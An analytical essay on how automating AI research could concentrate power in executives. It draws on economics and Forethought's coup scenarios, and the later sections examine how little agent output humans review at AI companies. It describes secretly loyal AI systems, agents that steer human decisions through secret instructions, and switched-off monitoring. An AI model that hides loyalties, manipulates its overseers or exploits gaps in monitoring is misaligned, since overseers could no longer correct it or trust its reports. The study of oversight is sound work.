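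"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef who learns to cook for a tycoon on a yacht. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him, and they each get half the value of the meals. If the skipper owns it, the chef needs the skipper's agreement too and gets only a third, even though the meals are just as good. Similarly, a researcher whose ideas are useful only with thousands of chips needs the agreement of whoever controls the chips.

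Researchers have had power for years without owning any chips. *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), by the economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales, helps explain why. They argued that power can come from access as well as ownership, where access means the ability to use or work with a critical resource, such as a machine, an idea or a person. Someone with access can become valuable to the firm by specialising in the resource, and she then has power because she can withdraw her skills. AI companies have let researchers work with their chips, code and unreleased models, and some have come to understand the systems better than anyone else.

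Automation weakens the power researchers get from their access, because a company can give the same access to AI agents. Once the company no longer needs a researcher's special knowledge, it can withdraw her access without losing much. New researchers might never get enough access to become hard to replace.

### How the price of compute limits pay

A researcher can't charge more than the cost of agents that do the same work equally well, and that cost is falling quickly. Suppose a researcher wants $10,000 to make a program run faster, and agents could do it equally well with $4,000 of compute. She can get at most $4,000. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. At that rate, a year later she could get at most about $300.

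A shortage of chips could raise that limit. If the company can't rent more chips, the agents have to use chips that would otherwise run something else, perhaps an experiment worth $15,000 to the company. The company would then gain by paying the researcher her $10,000 and running the experiment. Chips are sometimes scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in one quarter on compute rented at short notice, at significantly higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts.

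Economists would call this an argument from comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, people can still do the work that would be the most wasteful use of chips. Barnett (*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, 2025) replies that this may keep people in work but does not guarantee them a good wage. He argues that if AI can fully substitute for people, the cost of running it will eventually determine the minimum cost of labour. He was writing about whole economies, where he thinks wages could rise for many years first. AI researchers may have less time, because companies are automating their work sooner than most other work.

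### Can compute replace research labour?

A company that loses researchers can use compute to run agents in their place. It can also run more experiments and put less thought into choosing each one. How well the second option works depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which economists write as σ (sigma):

σ = % change in compute per researcher ÷ % change in the price of a researcher relative to compute

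If σ is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company spends a smaller share of its budget on researchers when they become more expensive. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. If σ is zero, they are useful only in a fixed ratio, such as one researcher to every thousand chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their formula for research effort, F, combines compute, K, and labour, L:

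F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. The estimate of σ is based on how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the cost of renting chips.

One version of the estimate counts all research compute equally. The other counts how many experiments a company could run on models close to the size of its largest, so each experiment takes more compute as those models grow. The first version gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes compute and labour close to perfect complements.

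The estimates conflict because chips got much cheaper relative to wages while models grew even faster. As the price of compute fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting compute for people. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests they could not easily use people instead.

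#### What each estimate would mean for researchers

Whitfill and Wu studied whether a shortage of compute would stop an intelligence explosion. Their estimates also matter for bargaining power, but the implications depend on whether AI agents can do the research.

| | Only people can do the research | Agents can do it too |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ well above 1) | The company can partly make up for a strike by running more experiments | Rivals with few chips can partly make up for them with better ideas |
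| Complements (σ near 0) | A strike leaves the chips with little useful work | Labour is plentiful, so power goes to whoever controls the chips |

In another invented example, compute and labour are perfect complements. A company has enough chips for 100 experiments a week, and each experiment needs one researcher for the week. If it has 80 researchers, it loses one experiment a week for each researcher who leaves. If agents then do the work of another 50, and we ignore the chips they run on, 30 people could leave without reducing the number of experiments. Complementarity therefore gives researchers a lot of leverage while they are scarce, but they lose most of it once agents end the shortage.

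The second estimate seems closer to how frontier research works, since a method that helps a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first estimate were correct, accounting for model size should not have changed the result. But their data are too weak to settle the matter. They could not separate researchers from other staff, and they assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed a lot.

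The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, and a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, and how much more with twice the compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that substituting labour for compute is probably easier in AI research than standard economic estimates suggest, which would make control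 of chips somewhat less decisive.

### What companies spend on compute and staff

The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute in 2024, more than the $700 million it spent on salaries for all its staff.

The gap may be much larger now. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly six times the $1.7 billion that Kabir reports for staff in the same quarter, although much of the compute was used to serve customers. R&D World quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro as saying that his team's compute also costs far more than its employees.

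Researchers can have a lot of leverage even if their pay is a small share of the budget. Anthropic's compute costs over $100 million a day, so it would lose a lot of money if a strike left even part of it idle, while a large pay rise for its researchers would add little to its total costs. Expensive compute therefore strengthens researchers' bargaining position as long as the company needs them to use it well, but it also gives the company a strong reason to develop agents that can do so without them.

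OpenAI is already using more of its research compute to run agents. Cunningham and colleagues report that in July 2026 OpenAI announced that the share devoted to running models for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was doubling roughly every month, a rate that would produce a 64-fold rise in six months. Both started from a low level, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still small compared with labour and experiments.

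### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a company that divides labour and compute to produce as much research as possible. In practice, the division also depends on what executives want and whom they trust.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, and Jan Leike, a safety researcher, led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and the company broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to the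 promised 20%.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a fifth of its computing power at the end of 2023 would have been little more than 1% of its total two years later.

Sutskever and Leike were about as hard to replace as any researchers in the field, but they could not make their employer keep a public promise it had made them. Sutskever's case is complicated because he had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and probably had little influence after Altman returned. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar work. Leaving gave him a new source of compute, but only because another company with chips wanted to hire him.

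Without the promised compute, the team still had its researchers, who could think, write and argue with colleagues. If it had consisted mostly of AI agents, refusing it compute would have left it with hardly any researchers.

Executives can use this power without breaking a promise. Most research compute goes on experiments, data and models that the company never releases (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). So managers influence the direction of research through many small decisions during the year, few of which outsiders would hear about.

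### Controlling the models without owning the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that own enormous numbers of chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a cloud provider may decide how much compute is available in practice, while a model provider decides what people may use its models for.

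Deployment control is the second of these powers, and unreleased models are the clearest example of it. Pistillo and colleagues describe the agents that companies use internally as the real frontier of AI capabilities. Running one of those agents requires the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so an outsider with a million chips can't run it, while an employee with permission can run it on a tiny fraction of the company's chips.

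Executives can also withhold a model from their own staff. A team assigned to test whether the company's newest model deceives people could get all the compute it asked for and still learn nothing about that model if executives let the team use only last year's.

Deployment control also covers what agents are allowed to do. Pistillo and colleagues list weakening oversight of agents among decisions that could have severe or irreversible effects. An executive who could authorise this alone could set thousands of agents to work on a project without the usual monitoring. She would not need more chips, and the cloud provider that owned the ones she was already using might not notice the change.

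### Could researchers start their own companies?

Researchers who dislike how a company uses its compute can try to raise money for their own. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever raised billions of dollars for Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines in 2025. Because investors would buy chips for people with rare knowledge, researchers could credibly threaten to leave and compete.

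These sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, $2 billion would pay for less than three weeks of compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that companies with less compute find it harder to run experiments.

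Companies with less compute have nonetheless stayed fairly close to the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. A new company might therefore be able to compete seriously with a much smaller budget than Anthropic's, although catching up with the leaders is easier than overtaking them.

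The bigger problem for researchers is that investors back those who leave to start companies because their knowledge is scarce. If agents at the leading companies could do the same research, investors would have less reason to back these researchers and more reason to buy shares in the leading companies. Automation would therefore make researchers both easier to replace and less able to start a rival.

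### Could outsiders rent the agents?

As long as AI companies sell their best models, a researcher who quits can rent the same kind of agents that replaced her. She doesn't need her old employer's permission if a rival will sell to her. She could also find chips, since Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies don't use much of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares are growing.

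This is a good reason to expect useful research to continue outside the companies, especially research that needs few experiments, but a weaker reason to expect outsiders to keep up. A company can give its own agents its private code and past experimental results, and it can use a new model for months before selling it. If AI progress doubled in speed, a model four months behind the best would be as far behind in capability as one eight months behind is today. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' own expectation that an early advantage could become "a durable lead" once models help build their successors.

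Being able to work elsewhere would also give a researcher little influence over her old employer. If she quit because her company planned to sell its model to a surveillance agency, she might use rented agents to study the model's dangers or develop a defence against it, but the company could still make the sale. Having a good alternative gives her leverage over that decision only if losing her would hurt the company.

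### Would suppliers take the gains?

Companies that rent their chips have to share the gains from automation with the chips' owners. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and spent 58% of it on compute and infrastructure. If agents replaced researchers, much of the money saved on pay could go to cloud providers and chip makers.

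Suppliers would not necessarily gain a say over the research as well. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Anthropic also rents computing power from several suppliers under long contracts, and any supplier that cut it off would lose an enormous customer. A supplier has more influence when a contract is about to expire or the company urgently needs more chips. Google may have the most influence, because it supplies Anthropic and also competes with it.

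The money and control that researchers lose could therefore go to different people. Suppliers may well take a large share of the money, but executives seem likely to gain most of the control over what a company researches and which models it runs, at least while several suppliers compete for its business.

### Could a government seize an automated company?

Executives could also lose that control to a government. A government that took over a frontier AI company today would get its models and whatever chips it could reach, but it would still need researchers willing to work for it. They could resign, do poor work or tell journalists what was happening. If AI agents did the research, the government would get the workforce along with the data centres. It might not need to seize the company formally, because it would need to pressure only a few executives.

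The 1952 seizure of American steel mills shows how much workers' cooperation can matter. President Truman seized the mills to keep them running during the Korean War, when a strike was about to begin. Production continued because the steelworkers were willing to work under government control. When the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful, they went on strike for more than seven weeks. The ruling didn't depend on the workers, so the law could still protect a company without workers from seizure.

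Seizing an automated company could also be difficult in practice. Some of its chips might be in other countries and belong to several suppliers. Its AI agents might refuse certain orders because of how the company had trained them, and the government would then need people who knew how to retrain them. But the government would need far fewer people than it does now, and it could offer each of them a lot of money or threaten them individually.

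Executives who replace their researchers with agents would lose the people whose refusal to cooperate makes the company hard to take over. A chief executive worried about this would have a selfish reason to keep some hard-to-replace researchers, even if agents could do their work more cheaply.

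## Would a few remaining overseers hold more power than researchers do now?

A chief executive who keeps a few hard-to-replace researchers as protection against a government takeover also has to get along with them. These researchers might be the only people left who direct the company's AI agents. Today, thousands of researchers share their influence and seldom use it together. Whether a dozen overseers would have more influence depends on how much they could affect the rest of the world and how much power the chief executive would have over them.

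### How replacing staff could concentrate power

Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson and two colleagues, starts from the premise that leaders need other people, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has long limited what leaders can do. In an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson adds that leaders who need supporters have to justify their actions, so they can't grab power too openly.

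Leaders could replace the remaining overseers with AI systems. Davidson and his colleagues don't assume that AI would obey every order by default, and they expect pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have their own reasons to want obedience. In one of the report's examples, a company builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests, but management argues that this would harm productivity, so the system refuses only illegal ones. The behavior of their replacements may be the last thing these engineers can bargain over.

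Fewer people would also have access to the strongest models. The report predicts fewer companies at the frontier, because costs are rising, a company that automates its research first may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Within a company, executives would restrict dangerous capabilities to fewer staff, and people whose work AI had taken over would no longer need the models. A chief executive could still demand unrestricted, unmonitored access, perhaps citing productivity.

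Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, points out that if AI helps someone do harm, other people can normally use AI to stop them. That doesn't work if their AI is much worse. So the report's conclusion depends on two changes: few people remain who could refuse or report an order, and those few have better AI than anyone who might oppose them.

### A project head who replaces his researchers

One of Forethought's scenarios is set in 2030, when the US government puts all frontier AI development into a single project and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead it. Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He then gives orders directly instead of working through dozens of human teams.

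Reeves then fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons. On the advice of an AI system that only he can use, he has all later systems made secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation can detect this, because none has comparable AI. The armed forces start using these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has military robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

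Reeves replaces his staff before he decides to seize anything, and he seems to believe that he is preventing a disaster. If he had still needed his teams, he would have had to persuade or deceive many of them. But in the scenario he also has a project without rivals, AI far beyond human experts and an army that can fight without soldiers, a combination that no head of an AI company has today.

### Concentration through cost-cutting

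A company could also lose most of its researchers without anyone planning to gain power. Agents may be cheaper, and people may slow down work that agents could do better alone, as a human player would now slow down a chess program. Executives who kept their staff out of loyalty, or to keep more human oversight, might fall behind rivals who didn't, and shareholders would question the expense.

Executives could give the important projects to agents without firing any researchers, and each decision might look sensible by itself. Rose Hadshar, another author of the coups report, described a similar route in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said layoffs and internal power struggles could leave a very small number of people in control of a huge AI workforce, with no dramatic moment at which democracy ended.

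Outsiders would lose influence as well. Boards, auditors, regulators and journalists already struggle to find out what happens inside AI companies. A journalist can at least look for a researcher willing to talk, but she would have far fewer people to ask if agents wrote the logs, incident reports and press statements.

A small group is also easier for its own government or a foreign one to coerce or corrupt. Anyone who wanted to tamper with a major model today would probably have to get past dozens of people who know something about how it was made.

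Small groups may also make worse decisions in good faith. Suppose a chief executive has a bad plan for controlling a very capable AI system. Among a hundred researchers, someone would probably see the flaw and say so, but five hand-picked colleagues might miss it or keep quiet. AI advisers that tend to flatter their users could also make the chief executive more confident in the plan. Large teams can be wrong together too, but the worse a plan is, the more likely someone in a large team is to object.

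This account is more convincing than the coup scenario because it assumes only that companies save money and that executives prefer not to be slowed down.

### Would anyone speak out?

Suppose, for illustration, that each insider who knows of a serious abuse has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each insider:

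chance of silence = 0.98ⁿ, where n is the number of insiders

The chance that nobody speaks out is about 2% with 200 insiders and about 90% with five. Five people would be as likely as the 200 to expose the abuse only if each had about a 55% chance of speaking out.

But colleagues don't decide independently. Suppose that in half of all companies people feel fairly safe and each has a 4% chance of speaking out, while in the other half everyone is too frightened to speak. The average is still 2%. With 200 insiders, however, the chance that nobody speaks out rises from 2% to 50%, because having more insiders makes no difference in the frightened half. With five insiders, the chance hardly changes.

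Outsiders may also refuse to act on one person's word. If a regulator needs three witnesses, and people again decide independently, a group of 200 insiders will provide them about 76% of the time, compared with about once in 13,000 cases for a group of five.

| Assumption | Outcome | 200 insiders | Five insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 2% each | Nobody speaks | 2% | 90% |
| 4% each in half of companies, 0% in the rest | Nobody speaks | 50% | 91% |
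| Independent, 2% each | Fewer than three speak | 24% | Over 99.9% |

The first row therefore overstates how much protection a large staff gives today, and so how much of it automation would remove. The loss in the last row is easier to overlook. A first whistleblower's example helps mainly by encouraging other witnesses to come forward, and a company with five insiders has few others to encourage.

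One person's silence can also lead others to stay silent. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds when soldiers expect it to succeed. Plotters sometimes gather the senior officers, announce that everyone present has agreed, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as support, so a minority can win even if most of the army dislikes the new leader.

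A chief executive could do the same with five overseers. A single objection would have more effect among five people than in an army, but the objector would have to raise it in front of the chief executive without knowing whether anyone else would join in.

### Who gains inside the small group?

The chief executive may have far more power than the other overseers. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents a theory of how political leaders stay in power, which helps to explain when this happens. In this theory, the "selectorate" is the people with a say in choosing the leader, and the "winning coalition" is the smallest group whose support the leader needs.

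A challenger can offer the leader's supporters a great deal to change sides, but may leave them out of the new coalition after taking office. If the coalition has W members and the selectorate has S, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of being included. When W is much smaller than S, defecting is very risky, so supporters stay loyal and the leader can give them less.

The size of the coalition also affects what supporters get. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' example, a leader has $1,000, which could buy something worth $20 to everyone in society. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead. If she needs 100, she could give them only $10 each, so they would prefer the thing that benefits everyone. Similarly, a chief executive could pay off five researchers much more cheaply than thousands, so one who needs thousands may have to offer something they all value,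 such as a promise to stay out of weapons work.

#### Applying the theory to an AI company

A company's directors legally choose its chief executive, and the overseers have no vote. OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 either, but Altman returned largely because they backed him. In an automated company, W could stand for the overseers the chief executive needs to keep the work going, and S for everyone who could do the overseers' job.

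If the leader rewards supporters only with money, and personal ties don't matter, the theory's condition for staying in power simplifies to:

share of the budget that supporters get = (1 − δ) ÷ (1 − δ × W/S)

Here δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much supporters value next year's rewards compared with this year's. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a chief executive has $1 billion a year to reward five overseers.

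| People who could do the job | W/S | Five overseers get | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | $101 million | $20 million |
| 10 | 50% | $182 million | $36 million |

The chief executive keeps the rest in both cases. The overseers get nearly twice as much when few people could replace them, even though their work is the same. More patient overseers would get less, because they would care more about the future rewards they might lose.

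Russia's tsars, for example, could appoint only aristocrats to senior government posts, whereas Stalin could appoint anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates knew he could easily replace them, and they were very submissive.

Automation would at first create a large pool of possible overseers, because thousands of researchers would have lost their influence and might want it back. The pool could then shrink as their knowledge went out of date and companies trained fewer beginners. If AI agents later learned to do the overseers' work, the supply of overseers would become almost unlimited. Forethought warns that a ruler could eventually replace even loyal supporters with AI. So overseers might have little bargaining power at first, gain more for a few years, and then lose nearly all of it.

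*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on the theory's use for authoritarian governments, criticizes it as a blunt instrument. It argues that the selectorate and the winning coalition are hard to identify where no formal rules govern how leaders change, and that the theory's supporters measured both badly. Companies do have such rules, but no formal rule determines which overseers a chief executive needs.

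The political scientist Jessica Weeks objects that members of small ruling groups usually have power of their own, from seniority or competence, and so don't lose everything when the leader falls. This is a good objection for AI companies. A famous scientist with tens of millions of dollars in shares would have much less to fear from dismissal than one of Stalin's officials did.

#### Two overseers with the same job

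Suppose a chief executive wants to switch off the monitoring of several thousand AI agents. One overseer, whom the chief executive can fire at will, refuses to approve this. If 500 people could do her job, the chief executive can replace her that afternoon with someone more cooperative. Her refusal delays the order by a few hours but doesn't stop it, though she can still tell a regulator what happened.

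Another overseer has a six-year term. Only the board can remove her, and only for serious misconduct. The company's systems won't switch off the monitoring without her approval. The chief executive has to persuade her, wait for her term to end or find a way around her. She has more power over this decision than any researcher has today, including the few who receive billion-dollar offers.

| | Many people could do her job | Almost nobody could |
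|---|---|---|
| **Serves at the chief executive's pleasure** | She can advise, and disclose what she knows | She can refuse until the company trains a successor |
| **Has tenure and a veto** | She can block certain decisions until her term ends | She can block those decisions and bargain over others |

Whether a veto limits a chief executive's power depends on which decisions it covers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that their results reverse when more than half of the selectorate must agree to replace a leader, because the leader then needs only enough supporters to block the change. If four of five overseers must agree to remove a chief executive, two loyal overseers can prevent it, whereas if all five must agree to switch off a safeguard, any one of them can keep it on.

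Tenure would also create risks. An overseer who was hard to dismiss might sell her approval or use it to protect a favourite project. Outsiders would have more reason to bribe or threaten her than to bribe or threaten an ordinary researcher. Several overseers with vetoes could also stop useful work by disagreeing.

### What might keep power spread out

Automation might increase the number of overseers. If AI tools let one person check ten times as much work, another overseer is worth more to the company, much as partial automation can make it worth hiring more researchers. Executives could also use agents to look for mistakes, audit decisions and report abuses. But executives have less reason to pay for checks on themselves than for more research, and an agent that audits the chief executive is of little use if the chief executive can turn it off. More overseers would also help only if they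 could understand what the agents were doing.

Rival companies could limit one another. In AXRP's interview, Davidson suggests that even two companies would provide much of the benefit, because each could check the other's models for hidden loyalties and the armed forces could use both. Competition seems to have lasted so far. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science benchmark. The same three still make the strongest public models, and open models are only a few months behind.

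This makes it much harder for one chief executive to seize a country, but it does little to limit what a chief executive can do inside the company. Competition is also one of the main reasons to replace the staff.

The first people to hold such power might lose it to a ruthless colleague, a politician or an AI system with aims of its own. Filan suggests that executives should be wary of using AI that can hide its loyalties from others, since it might be hiding something from them too. Davidson replies that executives who already trust a system enough to deploy it widely would probably trust it for this as well. The risk of losing power might still persuade some leaders to keep more people involved. But if they didn't, and then lost control, power would be just as concentrated in the hands of whoever had fought hardest for it.

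Hadshar and Qureshi discuss a broader objection that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including many people who are powerful now, so they should work together to prevent it. Hadshar thinks they might fail because events move too fast, they don't notice in time, or wars and unemployment distract them. Rising investments could also make many of them rich enough not to resist. This last point applies particularly well to AI researchers, whose shares in their employers could become more valuable if agents replaced their labor.

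### Which premises are weakest?

Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He thinks company leaders are quite likely to use AI to increase their own power somewhat, and that few effective checks limit them. He is less sure that an executive would try something egregious, or that it would work. The executive might be caught years later by a better test, and would also have to gain control of many military systems. He suggested that two such steps might each have a 40% chance, or 16% combined, but then wondered whether 10% was too low, because a head of state might also attempt a coup.

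The step from running an automated company to seizing a country is therefore the weakest part of the coup argument. But power could become dangerously concentrated even without a coup. A chief executive who could decide alone whether a widely used model helps with mass surveillance would already have a great deal of power.

A less obvious weakness of the argument is its premise that researchers act as a check now. They have rarely refused to work, and at OpenAI in 2023 they used their leverage to bring back a chief executive the board had removed. If researchers seldom resist, replacing them removes less of a check than the argument suggests.

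However, those disputes mostly concerned contracts and policies that many employees found acceptable. Far more researchers would probably refuse to help overthrow a government, though nobody has asked thousands of them to do so. They may be a strong check on executives who give the worst orders, even if they have little power in ordinary disputes. If so, automation would remove a stronger check than the record of failed campaigns suggests.

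It looks much more likely that AI can replace most researchers, given how quickly agents have taken over research tasks since early 2026. Fewer people within each company also seem likely to have access to the strongest models, although access has not narrowed much across companies.

The people at the top of an automated company would therefore probably have more power as a group than its researchers have now. The chief executive would hold most of that power. The other overseers would have a large share only if the company could not easily replace them, or if its rules gave them a veto and protected them from dismissal.

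## Can a few people direct a research workforce of AI agents?

An overseer's veto is useful only if she can tell which proposals to block. The agents she supervises may produce more work in a week than she could read in a lifetime, and may know far more about it than she does. She might then approve whatever they propose, which would leave her with much less control over the research than her position implies.

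### How a boss can lose control but keep the right to decide

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained how this happens among people. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both look into several possible projects. If the superior learns what each project would bring, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate learns this, she does best to approve his recommendation, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. He then has real authority, even though she keeps the formal authority to overrule him.

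Leaving out the cost of her own inquiries, the superior can expect to gain:

superior's gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

B is what her favourite project is worth to her. E is the chance that she learns enough to choose for herself, and e is the chance that he does. α (alpha) is the share of B that she gets on average from his favourite project, which measures how well their aims match. The table uses invented values of 100 for B and 90% for e.

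| Chance that she can choose for herself | How often his choice goes ahead | Her gain if α = 0.8 | Her gain if α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 86 | 64 |
| 5% | 86% | 73 | 31 |

A superior with too much to supervise moves from the first row of the table to the second. She loses about a seventh of her gain if her subordinate's aims match hers well, but more than half if they match badly. For an overseer of AI agents, α, the measure of how well aims match, depends on whether the agents pursue what the company intended. This matters more the less of their work she can examine herself.

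In the model, overload also has a benefit: subordinates work harder to find good projects when their boss is too busy to interfere much, since they are more likely to get their way. AI agents probably don't need that encouragement, so a company that overloads its overseers gains speed but little extra initiative.

Blind approval makes sense in the model only because the subordinate's favourite project never harms the superior. Aghion and Tirole add that if one of the projects would harm her, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate rules that one out. This works only if his information is "hard", meaning that she can verify it herself. An executive who doesn't understand a new training method could still insist on test results that another team can reproduce.

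### How much of the agents' work do people read?

Pistillo and colleagues collected the companies' figures on human review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. According to an ai.rud.is blog post (2026) on Anthropic's August risk report, which also gives a figure of about 50 a week, an automated second stage removes false alarms before researchers see anything.

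People read 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies that the agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and that people read at most one in a million of them. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from a March 2026 report that OpenAI sent between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions to people for review. The company may have changed its practice since then.

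Pistillo and colleagues' summary that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity makes the agents sound less supervised than they are. The figures behind it count only dedicated safety review and leave out engineers who read their agents' code before using it. At Google DeepMind, a person still steered or contributed to most code changes in October. But engineers who read their agents' code mainly check whether it works.

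It is also unclear how well the reviewers spot problems. Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws in the agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

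Most human review happens after the agent has acted. Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Aghion and Tirole call this arrangement "contingent delegation". The subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can intervene later. Stopping the work is disruptive, so the superior does it only when the harm looks large. The longer the superior waits, the more other work depends on what the subordinate did, and the more disruptive it is to stop.

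### One decision, from proposal to signature

Large training runs still need a person's approval in advance. In a hypothetical case, a research director asks her agents how best to train the company's next model. Over six weeks, they run 4,000 small experiments and abandon most of their initial ideas. They then write a twelve-page report that compares three plans and recommends the second. Other agents check the report and correct a few mistakes.

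The director has two days to read it. She can ask another team to repeat a few experiments, question the agents about an idea they rejected, and check how accurate their earlier forecasts were. But she can't easily tell whether a fourth plan, which the agents dropped in the second week, would have produced a safer model.

She sends the report to the chief executive and the safety committee with a one-page summary of the costs and risks. The company has reserved its chips from Monday, and every idle day would cost it millions of dollars. The chief executive asks whether the director agrees with the plan. They all sign, with the director assuming that the committee has examined the risks and the committee assuming that she understands the method.

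The agents made the most important choice when they reduced thirty ideas to three. Nobody broke a rule, and each person involved could have refused, but by the time they got involved there was little left to decide. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept a thesis if they don't get involved until it arrives. The director would have had more control if she had spent a day with the agents in the second week instead of two days at the end, and the committee would have had more if the chips had not been due to start on Monday.

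The agents' recommendation could also influence the people who read it. Pistillo and colleagues cite a recent trial in which each participant worked with an AI agent that had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some of them would have chosen it anyway, so the agents' influence accounts for only part of that figure. In a real company, agents could pick up a preference in training without anyone instructing them to favour an option.

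The chief executive may approve the agents' plan for a training run simply because the last ten worked. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) model a boss like this, who knows only how past projects turned out and must approve or veto the next one. Ten successful runs are good evidence that the agents can train a capable model, but weaker evidence about faults that might take years to appear.

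Companies could specify in advance which decisions agents may never make. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, according to Pistillo and colleagues, but has not said which.

### Warnings from the companies, and Piper's argument

OpenAI has warned that careless recursive self-improvement could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Anthropic expects that such a process could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI systems. A milder version of the problem already exists, since one company has reported that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

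In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that there isn't enough human attention to monitor all the agents AI companies hope to run. In Piper's scenario, the head of research would barely finish reading one AI-written report on the next generation of models before another arrived. A report might describe two years' worth of work done in two weeks, and she would have to rely on it without being sure she could trust the system that wrote it. Piper thinks the public has not grasped what the companies intend, and she wants governments to regulate them before this happens.

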